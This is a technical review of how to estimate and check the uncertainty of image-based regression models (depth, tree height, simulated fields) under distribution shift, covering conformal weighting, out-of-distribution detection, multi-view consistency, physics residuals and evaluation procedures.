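Estimating the weights requires target inputs but no target labels. A classifier learns to tell source inputs from target inputs, and if it gives an input a probability p of coming from the target, the weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). One of the classifiers gave a probability of 1 in about 2% of cases, which would make the weight infinite, so the team capped that classifier's probabilities at 0.99.

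Images have far more than five dimensions, which makes the ratio much harder to estimate. Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, avoid estimating it directly and prove that coverage is within a small error of the target. They tested the method on crime statistics and image classification, but not on dense maps.

Source and target data must also overlap. The weighted method gives the new example a weight too, and treats its unknown error as infinite. If this weight exceeds 10% of the total, the 90% interval is infinite. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) calls this the correct behaviour outside the range of the source data, because source errors give no information about errors there. For wings at steeper angles than any in training, the method would give no useful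 interval.

A concept shift is more dangerous because it may not trigger this refusal. If the inputs overlap but the rule has changed, the weights are finite and the method returns an ordinary interval. That interval would be far too narrow for the 25-metre roof that looks just like 10-metre roofs in the training data.

### What a small labelled sample from the target can fix

A few measurements from the new domain can correct an average bias and the overall size of the uncertainty. For example, the laser-based tree heights of Lang and colleagues were 0.9 metres too low in Africa, with a root mean square error of 3.1 metres. With 50 independent measurements there, this bias could be estimated with a standard error of about 0.4 metres, or 0.2 metres with 200. If the errors are Gaussian, a factor for rescaling the uncertainty, estimated from m independent measurements, has a relative standard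 error of about 1/√(2m), or 10% for 50 measurements and 5% for 200.

A 90% conformal interval requires at least 9 calibration values, and a 99% interval requires at least 99. Even with 50 values, the true coverage of a nominal 90% interval can range from about 81% to 97%, depending on which examples are in the calibration sample.

These calculations require independent errors, so the measurements should come from as many images or sites as possible rather than from many pixels in a few images.

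Multiplying every uncertainty estimate by the same factor leaves their ranking unchanged, so it cannot fix a poor one. Correcting the average bias does not remove errors that vary between images, and most of the depth models' scale errors varied in this way. Both corrections also apply only to the domain the sample came from, so a factor fitted in one new city may be wrong in another.

### Distance from the training data

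An alternative to ensemble disagreement is to measure how much an input differs from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Hornauer, Holzbock and Belagiannis, 2023) does this by training an extra decoder to reconstruct the input photograph from a depth network's features. The decoder trains only on familiar images, and the depth network stays unchanged. A large difference between the photograph and its reconstruction indicates an unfamiliar image.

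They trained a depth network on German driving scenes from KITTI and tested how well each signal separated KITTI images from three other kinds of image. The table gives AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Signal, averaged over the image | Indoor photographs | Indian roads | Computer-generated roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Difference between mirror images | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
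| Predicted variance | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Dropout | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

The network's root mean square error rose from 3.9 metres on KITTI to 15.8 metres on the computer-generated roads, but dropout and predicted variance tended to be lower on the generated roads. The experiment did not include a full ensemble. Results also depended on the network and training data. When the same architecture was trained on indoor scenes with reference depths, predicted variance did slightly better than reconstruction error (0.77 against 0.75).

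Reconstruction error detects changes in appearance, which do not always cause depth errors. Hornauer and colleagues attribute its success to colours that the decoder failed to reproduce, but a network may still predict depth accurately in an image with unusual colours. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) illustrates the same problem with a classifier. If it is trained on inputs near the boundary between two classes, it will probably work on inputs farther away, but if it is trained only on extreme inputs, it may fail near the boundary. How much a shift matters therefore depends on what the network has to learn, as well as on the distance from the training data. In the heart images of the 2023 benchmark, rejecting unfamiliar inputs barely improved coverage.

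Distance also misses changes that don't affect an image's appearance. Khan and Šiljak note that it scores each image by how it looks, so it can't detect that a floor is slippery if the floor looks the same as any other.

Using distance to adjust the uncertainty takes a moderate amount of extra work, since it requires an extra decoder or a model of the training features, and one more calculation per image. It can also make the uncertainty worse on familiar data. In *Beyond Accuracy*, an output layer based on a Gaussian process roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clear images. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) had better results for 3D object detection. When images were corrupted, ordinary corrections lost most of their benefit, while corrections that accounted for feature density consistently did better.

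### Agreement between views of a moving camera

A moving camera captures the same surface from several positions. If the surface is stationary and the predicted depths are right, every view must place it at the same point in space, so disagreement between views reveals errors even when there is only one network.

*Uncertainty from Motion for DNN Monocular Depth Estimation* (Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman, 2022) combines this idea with an ensemble. Its method, UfM, runs a different member on each video frame and collects the predictions in a cloud of 3D points. On eight video sequences, UfM did about as well as a full ensemble of ten while using 11.3% of the energy. But the cloud can grow to millions of points in a single room.

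*UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) replaced the points with Gaussians, blob-shaped regions that each represent part of a surface. The new method, UfM\*, processes one frame at a time.

1. One network predicts the depth map.
2. The method groups neighbouring pixels into Gaussians.
3. Using the known movement of the camera, it matches them with Gaussians from earlier frames that appear in the same part of the image.
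4. It measures how far apart the matched Gaussians are in space, comparing both position and shape, and updates a running average.
5. It converts these averages into an uncertainty for every pixel and adds the predicted variance if there is one.

Comparing whole regions can reveal errors that comparing separate points misses. If half of a chair's pixels are wrong in the same way in every frame and the rest change from frame to frame, UfM\* can mark the whole chair as uncertain. UfM\* needed only 695 Gaussians for one room.

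The team trained its networks on NYUv2 rooms and tested them on 100 video sequences from ScanNet, another indoor dataset. Calibration error here is the average gap between the predicted probability that a depth estimate is within 25% of the true depth and the share of estimates that actually are.

| Method | Calibration error | Energy per image (mJ) | Extra memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance head | 0.24 | 10 | 0.01 |
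| Ensemble of ten with variance heads | 0.17 | 1,857 | 1,245 |
| Variance head with UfM\* | 0.13 | 61 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble with UfM\*, one member per frame | 0.12 | 66 | 1,245 |

UfM\* on a single network was better calibrated than the full ensemble and used about 3% of the ensemble's energy. An optional smoothing step needs another 0.2 MB. The method also worked on Depth Anything V2 without an uncertainty output or retraining, with a calibration error of 0.14. On a miniature car, it processed 30 images per second using two processor cores.

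Part of this improvement may come simply from enlarging uncertainties that were too small. Sudhakar and colleagues found that UfM\* mainly corrected overconfident pixels and made some others underconfident, but they did not compare it with an ensemble with rescaled deviations. They measured only calibration, so the study doesn't show how well UfM\* ranks pixels by error.

The main weakness is that uncertainty can stay low when errors are consistent across frames. On outdoor driving, city and forest scenes, the networks trained on indoor scenes were almost always wrong, but their uncertainty stayed comparatively low with and without UfM\*. Predictions for the same surface may differ by only a metre between frames while all of them are tens of metres off.

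A wrong scale is hard to detect by comparing views. Suppose a network places everything 1.5 times too far away, and the camera moves 20 centimetres sideways while viewing a wall 2 metres away. Each prediction is wrong by about 1 metre, but the two estimated positions of the same point differ by only 0.5 × 20 = 10 centimetres. Because this difference grows with the camera's movement and the error grows with the distance to the wall, multiple views can reveal a scale error best for nearby surfaces and large movements, provided that the camera's movement is known in metres.

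The method also requires accurate camera positions, a stationary scene and overlapping views, so it does not apply to a single photograph. A person walking through the scene can create disagreement even if every depth is right.

### Violation of known physical laws

Some simulated fields allow a check without reference values, because the correct field must satisfy a known equation. For the heat equation, one inserts the predicted temperature û and calculates the residual

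r = ∂û/∂t − k ∂²û/∂x²

The residual of a correct solution is zero everywhere. Suppose k is 7 but a network predicts e^(−6.5t) sin x, so the wave fades too slowly. The residual is then 0.5 e^(−6.5t) sin x, which reveals the mistake even if all ensemble members share it.

For this equation, the residual also limits the error. If the temperature at both ends is right, the error is at most the initial error plus the sum over time of the largest residual at each moment. In the example, this limit is 0.5/6.5 = 0.077, while the actual error never exceeds 0.027. Other equations may not provide such a simple limit.

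A zero residual doesn't show that a prediction is correct, because an equation has many solutions. The prediction 1.2 e^(−7t) sin x satisfies the heat equation exactly, but every temperature is 20% too high. The check therefore also needs to compare the prediction with the known starting temperature. Checking only the total heat is weaker still, since errors with opposite signs can cancel in the sum.

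The check is reliable only if the assumed equation is correct. If the real material has a different k from the one assumed, the residual can be zero for a wrong prediction and large for a right one. The network must also predict every quantity in the equation. The car networks predict pressure and friction only on the body, while the equations for airflow involve velocity and pressure throughout the surrounding air. For photographs of rooms and forests, there is no comparable equation for depth or height.

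The extra work is mainly calculating derivatives, which usually takes much less computation than running the solver. But derivatives can be inaccurate on a coarse grid or near a sharp front, and then even a good prediction may have a large residual.

### The gap between a prediction and what happens next

Comparing a prediction with a later observation can detect even a concept shift. In their simulated robot task, Khan and Šiljak measured the difference between the predicted image features and those of the actual next frame. The table compares how much this difference grew with how much the error in the block's position grew.

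| Change | Growth of block error | Growth of observed gap | Growth ratio, observed gap | Growth ratio, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| More friction | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Shove, first step | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

The observed gap rose after every change, although by less than the position error. Measuring it requires no ensemble and almost no extra computation. Khan and Šiljak also mention a method by Cao and Bansal that applies conformal prediction to such gaps.

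The gap becomes available too late to correct the prediction it concerns. A robot detects that the floor is slippery only after the block has slid too far, when it can only replan the next step. The gap also does not directly measure the error at the 15th step of an imagined plan.

For a depth or height map, the later observation has to come from another measurement, such as a laser scan or a site visit. This may be practical at a few locations but not at every pixel. These measurements then serve as the small labelled sample described above.

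### A procedure for checking a variance map

First, name the decision that the map will support, because it determines which property matters.

| Decision | Property needed | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the worst pixels from each image | Ranking within an image | AUSE for each image |
| Choose which car designs to simulate again | Ranking of whole cases | AUSE over cases |
| Combine repeated measurements | Correct relative size of the variances | z-RMS in groups with similar stated deviations, which should be equal |
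| Stop a robot above a fixed uncertainty | Correct size after a shift | Coverage and growth ratio on shifted data |
| Report a region's average tree height | Correct uncertainty for the average | Coverage of regional averages |

Checking whether the network can detect the relevant change should come before testing its uncertainty. Khan and Šiljak recommend establishing whether the quantity in question can be identified from the network's inputs. Their two tests, training a classifier on the inputs and altering part of an input, can be used for this.

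The next step is to collect test sets with true values under deliberately different conditions, changing one condition at a time where possible. A depth model could be tested separately on a new camera, a new kind of room and bad weather. Digital zoom is easy to add because it needs no new reference depths. A height-mapping model needs to be tested on whole regions that were absent from training, since tiles near the training areas are too similar to them. Rescaling factors and thresholds should be fitted on source data only and then kept fixed, unless target labels will also be available when the model is in use.

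The next check is to compare the variance map with simple baselines. For depth, one baseline ranks pixels by predicted depth and another by their distance from the nearest edge. For long forecasts, the step number is a baseline. To test calibration as well, the typical error at each predicted depth can be fitted on source data and used as the stated deviation. A baseline that performs at least as well as the variance map does so with less computation. For tree heights, Schrödter and colleagues examined interval widths at forest borders and on slopes. Their network was more uncertain at borders when trained without a special loss for shifted reference positions, which suggests that some of the uncertainty there came from misplaced reference data.

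Finally, results should be reported separately for each image and each kind of shift. Suppose the 95% intervals cover 95% of pixels in 90 test images but only 40% in the other ten. The pooled coverage is 89.5%, which looks almost acceptable despite the severe failure on those ten images. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) found the same pattern in satellite image classification, where overall coverage above 90% could hide poor coverage in the worst region.

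Averaging over kinds of shift is just as misleading. In the test by Hornauer and colleagues, the difference between mirror images had an average AUROC of 0.78, which combined 0.97 for indoor photographs with 0.60 for Indian roads. A car maker planning to sell in India would need the result for Indian roads. Resampling whole images, sites or cars, rather than pixels, shows how precise each result is.
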